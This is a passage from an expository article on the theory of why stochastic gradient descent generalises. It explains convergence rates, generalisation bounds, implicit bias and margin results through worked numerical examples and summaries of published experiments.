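# Why SGD generalises: what convergence rates, generalisation bounds and max-margin results each explain

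## What does it mean to explain why SGD generalises?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It starts with random values for a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and changes them in many small steps, each of which uses a few training examples to reduce the network's error. A network generalises if it also does well on examples it wasn't trained on. Large networks can usually fit their training examples in a vast number of ways, many of them useless on new data, yet the networks SGD produces tend to generalise. Theorists have studied how fast training reduces the error, how much worse a network can do on new data than in training, and which of the many solutions training approaches.

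### Training loss, population risk and the gap

In supervised learning a researcher has n training examples, each consisting of an input x (an image, say) and a label y, and assumes that they come independently from one distribution. A model with weights w turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ measures how bad that prediction is. The training loss, also known as the empirical risk, is the average over the examples at hand:

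L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution:

R(w) = E[ℓ(w; x, y)]

The generalisation gap is R(w) − L(w). Researchers don't know the data distribution, so they can't compute R exactly and instead estimate it on a test set not used in training. In classification, the loss can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. L is then the share of training examples the model gets wrong, and R is the probability that it gets a new example wrong.

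For weights fixed before anyone sees the data, the gap between risk and training loss is zero on average. Training makes the weights depend on the same sample used to evaluate them, so the training loss may understate the risk (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

Gradient descent lowers the training loss by moving the weights a little way against its gradient ∇L, the vector of slopes that points in the direction of steepest increase:

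w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here t counts the steps and η is the step size, or learning rate. Each step needs a pass through the whole training set, which is expensive when n is large. SGD instead draws one example i at random and uses its gradient alone:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇ℓ(w(t); xᵢ, yᵢ)

In practice, SGD usually averages the gradients of a small random batch. Each example is equally likely to be chosen, so the batch's average gradient equals ∇L on average, and SGD behaves like gradient descent with noise.

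Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, distinguishes two versions of SGD. If every step uses a new example, the random gradient is correct on average for the population risk R, so SGD minimises R directly. If SGD reuses a fixed training set, as it often does in practice, the random gradient is correct on average only for the training loss L. Good performance on new data then needs explaining, because the updates use only the training set.

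### Many solutions fit the same data

An interpolating solution is a choice of weights that makes a model fit every training example. When a model has more weights than there are training examples, it typically has infinitely many such solutions. Zhao gives a small case that amounts to a linear model with two weights, trained on one example with features (1, 2) and label 1. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit it perfectly. These include (1/5, 2/5), which is the solution nearest to the origin; (0, 1/2), which ignores the first feature; and (−99, 50). On a new input with features (3, 1), these three solutions predict 1, 0.5 and −247.

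In higher dimensions, a linear model can also fit the labels exactly in infinitely many ways if it has more features than examples and the inputs are linearly independent (Sutherland, 2025, *Implicit Regularization and Margins*). If we take one solution and add any vector at right angles to all the training inputs, the predictions on the training set stay the same, but predictions on other inputs can change by any amount.

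Deep networks also have good and bad interpolating solutions. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) produced both kinds for the same network. They trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on the 50,000 labelled pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set, using SGD without momentum, penalties on large weights or altered copies of the images. From random initial weights, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 84.8% on the test set. When they started instead from weights trained to fit random labels, training on the correct labels again reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was only 56.0%.

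SGD moved the weights by about 20% of their final size from the bad starting point, compared with roughly 95% from a random start, so in effect it stopped at a nearby fit. When Liu and colleagues penalised large weights and added altered copies of the images to the training data, the damage almost disappeared, with test accuracy at 94.2% from the bad start and 94.7% from the random one. SGD therefore does not avoid bad solutions from every starting point, and any account of why it generalises has to include the initial weights and any explicit regularisation.

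### Separable data and margins

Much of the theory concerns a simpler model, the linear classifier. It labels an input +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, a weighted sum of the input's features. The inputs for which w·x = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Training data are linearly separable if some w gets every label right, that is, if yᵢ w·xᵢ > 0 for every i. The margin of such a w is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example:

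margin(w) = minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖

Suppose two crosses (label +1) lie at (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two circles (label −1) lie at (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). The vertical axis separates the classes with a margin of 1, the distance from the axis to the nearest cross and the nearest circle. The diagonal x + y = 0 also separates them, and all four points lie about 2.83 units from it, the largest margin of any line through the origin. The max-margin direction is the direction of the weight vector perpendicular to this diagonal, here (1, 1). The diagonal would correctly classify a new cross at (−0.5, 3), while the vertical axis would misclassify it. The results would be reversed for a new circle at the same point, so whether a wide margin helps depends on where new points of each class fall.

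The hard-margin support vector machine, an older classification method, finds this direction by solving a constrained problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i

Sutherland explains why this maximises the margin. Rescaling w does not move the boundary, so we can fix the smallest value of yᵢ w·xᵢ at 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w that meets this condition has the widest margin. For the four points above, that w is (1/4, 1/4).

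### Why only the direction can settle

Gradient descent needs a smooth loss because a count of mistakes has zero slope almost everywhere. The loss is a function of u = y w·x, which is positive when the predicted label is right and large when the example lies far on the correct side. The usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)). Theorists often replace it with the exponential loss, e^(−u), which is nearly identical for large u and easier to analyse. Networks with more than two classes use cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss.

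Both losses shrink towards zero as u grows but never reach it, so the training loss has no finite minimiser on separable data. For any weights, adding a vector that separates the data increases every uᵢ and so decreases every term of the training loss. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) reaches the same conclusion by showing that the gradient is not zero at any finite w.

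For the four points on graph paper, the weights (1/4, 1/4) give an average logistic loss of 0.31. Making the weights ten times as long reduces the loss to 0.000045 without moving the boundary. Lengthening the vector (1, 0), whose boundary is the vertical axis, also brings the loss close to zero. Any separating direction can therefore give a loss close to zero, even if its margin is tiny.

Since the length of w(t) goes to infinity, the weights have no limit. Their direction, w(t)/‖w(t)‖, may still converge, which is called directional convergence. The direction alone determines which label each input gets. Soudry and colleagues proved that for gradient descent on linearly separable data, the limit is the max-margin direction.

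### Three questions, three kinds of theorem

Zhao separates three questions about training: whether the loss can reach zero, which interpolating solution training selects, and whether that solution will work on new data. Theorists have a different kind of result for each.

A convergence rate describes how fast the loss falls. It might guarantee that after t steps the training loss is within C/t of its lowest possible value, for some constant C. Such results need assumptions about the shape of the loss and the size of the steps, but when they concern the training loss, they need none about new data. Weissmann devotes more than a hundred pages to convergence and sets generalisation aside at the outset. Training speed would not have distinguished the good and bad networks of Liu and colleagues, because training reached 100% accuracy about equally fast from either kind of starting point.

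A generalisation bound limits how large the gap R(w) − L(w) can be. It usually guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the gap is at most some ε, which depends on n, δ and a measure of the model's complexity or the algorithm's sensitivity to its data. The two ResNet18 networks had gaps of about 15 and 44 percentage points, so a bound that covers both must be at least about 44 points, which is loose for the network with the smaller gap.

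Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training algorithm to end at certain solutions even though no explicit penalty favours them. A characterisation of this bias identifies the solution that training approaches, as the max-margin theorem does for linear classifiers. Zhao warns that whether this bias helps depends on the data and the architecture.

Population risk is the training loss plus the generalisation gap. Proving that the loss becomes small, and bounding the gap tightly enough, would therefore show that a model works on new data without identifying which solution training found. A small enough bound is hard to find when the same architecture also contains solutions that generalise badly. Knowing a property of the solution can help, because a bound may be small for solutions with that property. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022)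 gives the example of linear classifiers with more features than examples. Infinitely many directions fit the data and some of them generalise badly, but gradient descent converges to the one with the largest margin, and standard bounds guarantee low risk for classifiers whose margin is large.

### Where the idea of implicit bias came from

Research on which solution training selects in deep learning goes back to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014), which examined whether a network's size controls how well it generalises. On the classical view it should, because a larger network can represent more functions. As size increases, test error should first fall as the network becomes able to capture the pattern in the data, then rise as it begins to fit accidents of the sample.

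They trained networks with a single hidden layer, of increasing width, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, shrinking the images to 100 pixels. They used SGD with momentum and no explicit regularisation, and ran it to convergence. Because cross-entropy never reaches zero, they altered it very slightly so that confident correct predictions had zero loss, which let them say that training had reached a minimum. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Wider networks could not fit the training data any better, but their test error kept falling, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples.

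Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks generalised better only because they could represent the true pattern more accurately. They trained a very small network, with four hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced every label in the data with that network's prediction. Any network at least as wide could then represent the pattern exactly, so extra width could not improve the representation. Test error still fell as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero. This happened even when they randomised 5% of the labels, which should have given the larger networks something to overfit.

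They suggested that optimisation itself biases training towards solutions of low complexity. They did not know which notion of complexity was relevant, but guessed that it was some norm of the weights, by analogy with matrix factorisation, where limiting the norm of the factors often works better than limiting their number. The noise in SGD did not seem to be essential, because batch conjugate gradient descent, a deterministic method, gave almost identical results. The idea of such a bias had some precedent. Soudry and colleagues point to research on AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, which Schapire and colleagues had connected with large margins in 1998.

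One step in the 2014 argument now looks less secure. Neyshabur and colleagues claimed, without measuring it, that the vast majority of zero-training-error weight settings in large networks would overfit badly, so something in the optimiser must steer training away from them. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, use no optimiser and instead draw weights uniformly at random from all those, within a bounded range, that fit the data. They prove that if a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a random interpolating network of larger width W and depth D has an error rate of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples. With enough examples, most interpolating solutions in this setting therefore generalise well, and the architecture accounts for part of what the 2014 paper credited to optimisation.

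Any contribution the optimiser makes to generalisation is hard to identify outside simple models. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, report that implicit regularisation is widely believed to be essential to deep learning's success, but find that rigorous analysis mostly covers matrix factorisation, shallow or linear networks, and gradient descent on the full training set.

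## What does a convergence rate tell us about the solution?

The standard convergence rate for SGD applies to convex losses, whose graphs never go below any of their tangents. Squared and logistic losses are convex in the weights of a linear model, but usually not in the weights of a deep network. The proof is short and uses few facts about the solution.

### The standard rate

The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) derives the rate by following the distance from the weights to a fixed comparison point u. Let f be the loss that SGD minimises and g(t) the random gradient at step t. Suppose that g(t) equals ∇f(w(t)) on average and is never longer than G. Since w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t), expanding the squared distance gives

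‖w(t+1) − u‖² = ‖w(t) − u‖² − 2η g(t)·(w(t) − u) + η²‖g(t)‖²

The last term is at most η²G². For the middle term, convexity implies that ∇f(w)·(w − u) ≥ f(w) − f(u) for any w. Taking expectations,

E‖w(t+1) − u‖² ≤ E‖w(t) − u‖² − 2η E[f(w(t)) − f(u)] + η²G²

When the loss at w(t) is well above the loss at u, the step therefore brings the weights closer to u on average. This can't go on for ever, because a distance can't fall below zero. If we add up the inequality over T steps, the intermediate distances cancel. We can also drop the final distance, which is not negative. With D for the distance from the starting weights to u, this leaves

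2η Σₜ E[f(w(t)) − f(u)] ≤ D² + Tη²G²

Now divide by 2ηT. Because f is convex, the loss at the average w̄ of the T weight vectors is no higher than the average of their losses, so

E[f(w̄)] − f(u) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

Larger steps shrink the first term and increase the second. The bound is smallest when η = D/(G√T), which makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of DG/√T.

Suppose D = 10, G = 2 and T = 10,000. The step size is then 0.05 and each term of the bound is 0.1, so the expected loss at w̄ is at most 0.2 above the loss at u. Reducing the bound to 0.02 takes a million steps.

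People usually keep the last weights rather than the average. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for the last weights. With a constant step size, this bound is larger than the one for the average by a factor that grows like the square root of log T and is about 3.3 at 10,000 steps. The logarithm disappears if the step size stays constant for most of training and then falls linearly to zero.

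Schaipp and colleagues found that their bound has almost the same shape as the loss curve of a language model with 210 million weights, including a sudden drop when the step size starts to fall. They also used the bound to choose step sizes for continued training, which worked better than keeping the old ones. The theorem does not cover these models, because their losses are not convex and the researchers trained them with AdamW, a relative of SGD. Even so, the match suggests that convergence theory partly describes how fast networks train.

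### Any minimiser will do

The comparison point u enters the bound only through its loss f(u) and its distance D from the start. The proof doesn't require u to be a minimiser, and Schaipp and colleagues call it "an arbitrary point of interest". If f has many minimisers, the theorem holds for each, with its own D. The minimiser nearest the start gives the smallest bound, but all of these bounds limit only the loss at w̄. None of them implies that training ends near the minimiser chosen as u.

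The proof does limit somewhat where the weights can go. If u is a minimiser, f(w(t)) − f(u) is never negative, so the expected squared distance to u after T steps is at most D² + Tη²G², which is 2D² with the step size above. For D = 10, the weights typically stay within about 14 of u. When the minimisers form a line or a plane, as they do in a linear model with more features than examples, infinitely many other minimisers lie within that distance of u.

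On separable data, where the logistic loss has no minimiser, u has to be a finite vector with low loss.

### When the loss is not convex

Without convexity, the guarantee is weaker because a small gradient no longer implies a low loss. We usually assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate as the weights move. A small step then lowers the loss by about η‖∇f(w)‖² on average, minus a term proportional to η² that comes from noise and curvature. The loss can't fall below its lowest value, so the gradient can't stay large.

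Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, used this idea to bound the number of steps needed to find an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. In the *Handbook*'s version, the smallest expected squared gradient over T steps is at most C/√T, where C depends on the problem. Reaching a gradient of length ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, so halving ε takes 16 times as many.

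*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proved that no method relying on such noisy gradients can do better in the worst case. The guarantee also covers only the best step or the average over steps. According to *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019), a step fixed in advance, such as the last, has no useful worst-case bound that is independent of the number of weights.

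The gradient is zero at a minimum, but also at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. This theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a low training loss. It also doesn't distinguish interpolating solutions that generalise well from those that don't, since the gradient of a smooth loss is zero wherever the loss reaches its minimum.

### One pass over the data

So far f could be any loss whose gradient SGD gets right on average. If SGD uses each training example only once, f can be the population risk R, because each new example is independent of the current weights. The convex proof then goes through unchanged. With n examples there are n steps, and

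E[R(w̄)] ≤ R(u) + DG/√n

In *SGD*, Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan credit this result to Nemirovski and Yudin (1983). The number of weights does not appear in the bound, although D and G may grow with model size. With D = 10, G = 2 and 10,000 examples, the expected risk is at most 0.2 above that of u.

A convergence rate for the population risk R is itself a generalisation guarantee. It requires no bound on the generalisation gap and no knowledge of which solution SGD reaches. Kale and colleagues construct convex problems where SGD learns but no regulariser can explain its success. The rate doesn't distinguish between minimisers of R, but this matters little. They all perform equally well on new data from the same distribution, which may not be true of minimisers of the training loss.

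A good convergence rate for population risk doesn't guarantee that the solution fits the training set. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct convex problems where one pass of SGD achieves the best possible rate for population risk but leaves the training loss well above its minimum, however large the training set is. The generalisation gap is also large on these problems, so a small gap can't be the reason SGD succeeds on them.

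Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, give an example simple enough to calculate by hand. A linear model trains on one example with label 1. The first feature is a signal equal to √γ, and the remaining d features are irrelevant, with squares that add up to d. On new data the label is the first feature divided by √γ, and the irrelevant features are random noise. One SGD step from zero gives weights ηx, with squared errors

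training error = ((γ + d)η − 1)²

test error = (γη − 1)² + dη²

When γ = 100 and d = 1,000, a step size of 1/1,100 fits the training example exactly, but the test error is 0.83, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. A step size of 1/110 reduces the test error to 0.09, but the model then predicts 10 instead of 1 on the training example, a squared error of 81. The larger step puts enough weight on the signal. It also puts weight on the irrelevant features, whose contributions add up on the training example but mostly cancel on new ones.

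For deep networks, the non-convex theorem implies only that the gradient of the population risk is small at some step of a single pass. The risk itself may still be high at that step.

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that developers trained most early large language models for a single epoch, or one pass over the data. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers increasingly have to reuse a fixed collection many times.

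### Why the argument fails when data are reused

On a second pass, the weights already depend on the example that SGD is about to use, so its gradient no longer averages to ∇R(w(t)), even though the example came from the data distribution. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) points out that a second epoch repeats every example, which fresh draws from that distribution would rarely do. If SGD picks examples at random from the fixed training set, the proof still works with f = L, but it bounds only the training loss.

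Vansover-Hager and colleagues showed that with a step size of order 1/√n, which is optimal for one pass, a second pass can raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant independent of n. In outline, the weights stay close to their starting point during the first pass, while tiny changes in them encode the examples used so far. There is a direction in which moving the weights adds no penalty on any training example but adds one on half of all new examples. During the second pass, the gradients push the weights in that direction.

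From the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk of SGD is provably of order 1/(ηT) + η√T, where η is the step size and T counts all steps so far. Smaller steps reduce the second term, but after two passes over n training examples, even the best step size leaves a worst-case excess risk of order n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) after one pass.

These problems are worst cases whose losses have sharp corners. In other problems, reusing data often helps. For linear regression, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that one pass can be far from optimal when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, while many passes with a suitable step size reach the best possible rate. For language models, *Train Smarter, Not Longer* cites evidence that returns diminish after about four epochs, but also that one model improved over as many as 12 epochs on synthetic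 data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that text stays useful for more epochs when there is more of it per model weight. Training on the same text for long enough can still raise held-out loss. The one-pass proof does not explain these results, and according to *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026), a precise theory of SGD with reused data is still largely missing.

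One remedy is to limit the length of the weights. *Week 10* (Wang, 2026), a set of lecture slides, does this for a convex loss by keeping the weights within distance B of the origin. The excess risk is then at most of order BG/√T + BG/√n. The first term is the convergence rate on the training loss, and the second bounds the generalisation gap. Ordinary SGD has no such limit, so the length of its weights depends on which solution it reaches.

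### Two runs with the same losses

A single training example can show that the loss doesn't determine the solution. Let x = (1, 2) with target 5, and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(w·x − 5)². Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the example exactly. The gradient is (w·x − 5)x, and with one example SGD is the same as gradient descent. We run SGD twice with step size 0.1, once from (0, 0) and once from (2, −1). The prediction w·x is 0 at both starting points.

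| Step | Weights from (0, 0) | Weights from (2, −1) | Prediction for (1, 2) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 3.125 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | (2.75, 0.5) | 3.75 | 0.781 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | (2.875, 0.75) | 4.375 | 0.195 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 5 | 0 |

In both runs, the error halves at each step, so the loss falls by a factor of four each time. We couldn't tell the runs apart even with an exact formula for the loss at every step. Yet on the new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 3. Either could be right, depending on whether the true rule is x₁ + 2x₂ or 3x₁ + x₂.

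The standard rate doesn't distinguish between the runs either, because D and G are the same for both. Each run starts √5 from its nearest minimiser, and the gradients are identical. For the run from (0, 0), we could also choose u = (3, 1), the limit of the other run. The bound would still hold, with D = √10, even though this run never reaches that point.

### The nearest fitting solution

The two runs differ only in the part of the weights that training never changes. Every gradient is a multiple of x, so the weights can move only along the direction (1, 2). The difference between the two starting points, (2, −1), is at right angles to x, so it has no effect on the training prediction and is unchanged at the end of training.

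The same reasoning gives the limit for any number of examples. The gradient of the squared loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total movement w(∞) − w(0) is also a weighted sum of them. Suppose training converges to weights w(∞) that fit every example, and let v be any other solution that fits. Both make the same predictions on the training set, so v − w(∞) is at right angles to every training input, and therefore to the total movement. By Pythagoras,

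‖v − w(0)‖² = ‖w(∞) − w(0)‖² + ‖v − w(∞)‖²

The distance from the start to v is therefore greater than the distance to w(∞). Training ends at the fitting solution nearest its starting point. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs, which we assume are linearly independent, and y is the vector of targets, then Sutherland's formula for the limit is equivalent to

w(∞) = w(0) + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw(0))

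In the example, XXᵀ = 5 and both starts have an error of 5, so the formula adds (1, 2) to each. The fitting solution nearest to zero is the shortest one, called the minimum-norm solution. Here it is (1, 2), which has length 2.24, while (3, 1) has length 3.16.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, note that the argument also covers SGD, because the gradient on any batch is a weighted sum of training inputs. The limit doesn't depend on the batch size or the step size, as long as training converges to a fit. In our example that requires a step size η below 0.4, since each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η. The result extends beyond squared loss to any loss that is smallest at one finite prediction, so it doesn't cover the logistic loss.

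This characterisation identifies the solution exactly, but the minimum-norm solution may still generalise badly. In Ranade and Sahai's one-example problem, it fits the example exactly but has a test error of 0.83, and a single larger step did much better. More data reduce the error slowly. With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and 500 training examples, the minimum-norm solution's test error is about 0.25. The best weighted sum of training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples, without fitting them.

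## What does a generalisation bound tell us about the solution?

When SGD reuses its data, a convergence rate limits only the training loss, so theorists need a separate bound on the generalisation gap.

### One bound for a whole class

Suppose first that we fix a classifier h before drawing n examples. Its mistakes on them are independent trials, so the fraction it gets wrong, L(h), should be close to its error probability R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

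P(|R(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, a fixed network's error rate on those examples and its expected error rate on new data differ by at most 1.4 percentage points with 95% probability. This is why we can estimate a trained network's error from a test set. The network doesn't depend on the test examples, so we can treat it as fixed.

On the training set this reasoning fails, because training chose h to suit those examples. Uniform convergence gets round the problem by covering every model that training could have chosen. A class H of models satisfies a uniform convergence bound ε if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

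|R(h) − L(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H at once

The trained model belongs to H, so the bound holds for it no matter how training found it.

When H is finite, the proof takes one more step. The chance that at least one model has a gap above ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2|H|e^(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of models. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(log(2|H|/δ) / 2n)

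With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.023 for 1,000 classifiers and only 0.030 for a million, because ε depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers. But a neural network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power 53 million possible settings. Even with 50,000 examples, the formula then gives ε = 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing we didn't already know.

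Counting models also fails when the weights are real numbers, because the class is then infinite. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension can be used instead. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. Straight lines in the plane can split a suitable set of three points in all eight ways but no set of four in all 16, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class with VC dimension d, the gap is at most of order √(d log n / n).

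Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that a class of functions has uniform convergence under every data distribution exactly when a measure of its capacity, such as the VC dimension, is finite. Capacity need not depend on the number of parameters. For example, the class of sine curves with a single adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension.

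Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit coin flips on the inputs at hand. We give each input a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model whose outputs agree best with these labels, and average over many sets of flips:

Rad(H) = E[max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ)]

For classifiers with outputs ±1, Rad(H) is 1 if, for every sequence of flips, some model matches it perfectly, and close to 0 if no model does much better than chance. The gap is at most a small multiple of Rad(H), plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

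### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in effect ran this coin-flip test on real networks. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with SGD, then replaced every training label with a random one of the ten classes and trained again with the same settings. The results below come from training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or altered copies of the images.

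| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing because there was nothing to learn. Training took perhaps 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as on the true labels, according to the retrospective *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, whose title is an admitted exaggeration. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy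 on more than a million random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of random labels. As it increased, training accuracy stayed perfect while test error rose steadily towards 90%. So the networks could fit the noise and still use whatever signal remained.

A bound that depends only on the model class and the number of examples has the same value for true and random labels. The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of 90 percentage points on random labels, so the bound must be at least that large, even though the gap on true labels is only 14 points. Rademacher complexity is close to 1 almost by definition, and VC bounds fail for the same reason.

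Considering only the part of the class that SGD can reach doesn't solve the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that SGD itself found the networks that fit random labels, so that part isn't simple either. Uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one example can change a model's loss under any labelling, has the same problem.

Explicit regularisation didn't account for the difference. Weight decay and random cropping together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, which is useful but only a small part of its improvement over chance.

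### Measuring the trained network

These experiments do not rule out bounds whose values depend on the trained network. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a well-known bound of this kind in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). Their bound uses two measurements of the trained network.

The first is how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the input. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Common activation functions don't stretch distances, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input. Bartlett and colleagues multiply this product by a correction for how far the weights lie from fixed reference matrices, often zero. The result is the spectral complexity, S.

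The second measurement is the margin, which for a network usually means a difference in outputs, not a distance. It is the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class. With high probability, for every network and every threshold γ > 0,

population error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + O(BS/(γ√n))

Here B is the typical length of an input, and we omit logarithmic factors and a small term that depends on δ. The bound is small if the network classifies most training examples with a margin that is large relative to S.

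Margins are meaningless without this comparison. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin but changes no prediction, so repeated doubling could make a bound that used raw margins as small as we like. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that such a bound would be invalid. In the version above, S doubles as well, so the ratio stays the same.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, once with true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar. After division by spectral complexity, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones, so the bound distinguishes the network that generalises from the one that doesn't. The normalised margins stabilised during training while the weights kept growing.

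Bartlett and colleagues took this as a sign that SGD selects networks whose complexity matches the difficulty of the task, but the theorem doesn't show this. It holds for any network with the same measurements, even one whose weights were chosen by hand, and S and the margins are known only after training. The proof doesn't explain why SGD on true labels should produce a large normalised margin.

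### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a different problem, with how bounds change as the training set grows. A useful bound should shrink roughly as fast as the test error does. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using one example per step, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

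Test error fell like n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. But as n grew, the weights moved further from their starting point, and the product of their spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. As a result, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a related one grew like n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the test error by a factor of 2.7 but makes the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the failure depends on the training method. Still, it suggests that loose constants are not the only problem.

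Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence itself, using a linear classifier that can be analysed by hand. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise z is independent of the label and has D independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

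Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase y w·x. The final weights are therefore the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, with signal part 2nu and noise part Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ.

On a new example, the signal contributes 2nu·2u = 4 to y w·x. The noise contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 with 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates. The sum is almost always positive, so the classifier gets fewer than one new example in 10,000 wrong.

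The weights already contain each training example's noise, so on that example the noise adds z·z, or about 32, to y w·x. We can build a mirrored training set by keeping every signal and label but reversing the sign of the noise. Each example's noise then contributes about −32, so y w·x is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every mirrored example wrong.

The mirrored set is just as probable as the original, because a Gaussian is symmetric about zero. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction δ of possible training sets, but removing one set from every mirrored pair would exclude half of them. If δ is at most 1/4, some pair remains in which the classifier trained on one set has an error of 1 on the other, although its population error is close to 0. The bound must be at least as large as this difference, so it can't be much below 1.

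Nagarajan and Kolter prove that even if we restrict the class to the classifiers that training actually produces, all with population error below a small ε, the best uniform convergence bound is still at least 1 − ε. Knowing the implicit bias exactly therefore wouldn't make a bound of this type informative.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. They trained it to separate two classes of points, which lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell about like 1/√n as the training set size n grew from roughly 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network misclassified all of the moved points. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearby part of the other sphere, but near new points it usually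 ran between the spheres. The moved dataset has the same distribution as the original, so the argument from the linear example applies, though here it rests on measurements of a trained network.

### Which bounds does this defeat?

The argument shows that two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be below or above population error, fail in these examples. They fail even when the class contains only the models that training outputs, and even when the bound takes a different value for each model. PAC-Bayes bounds, described below, are usually stated in one direction, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that they are also nearly vacuous in these examples.

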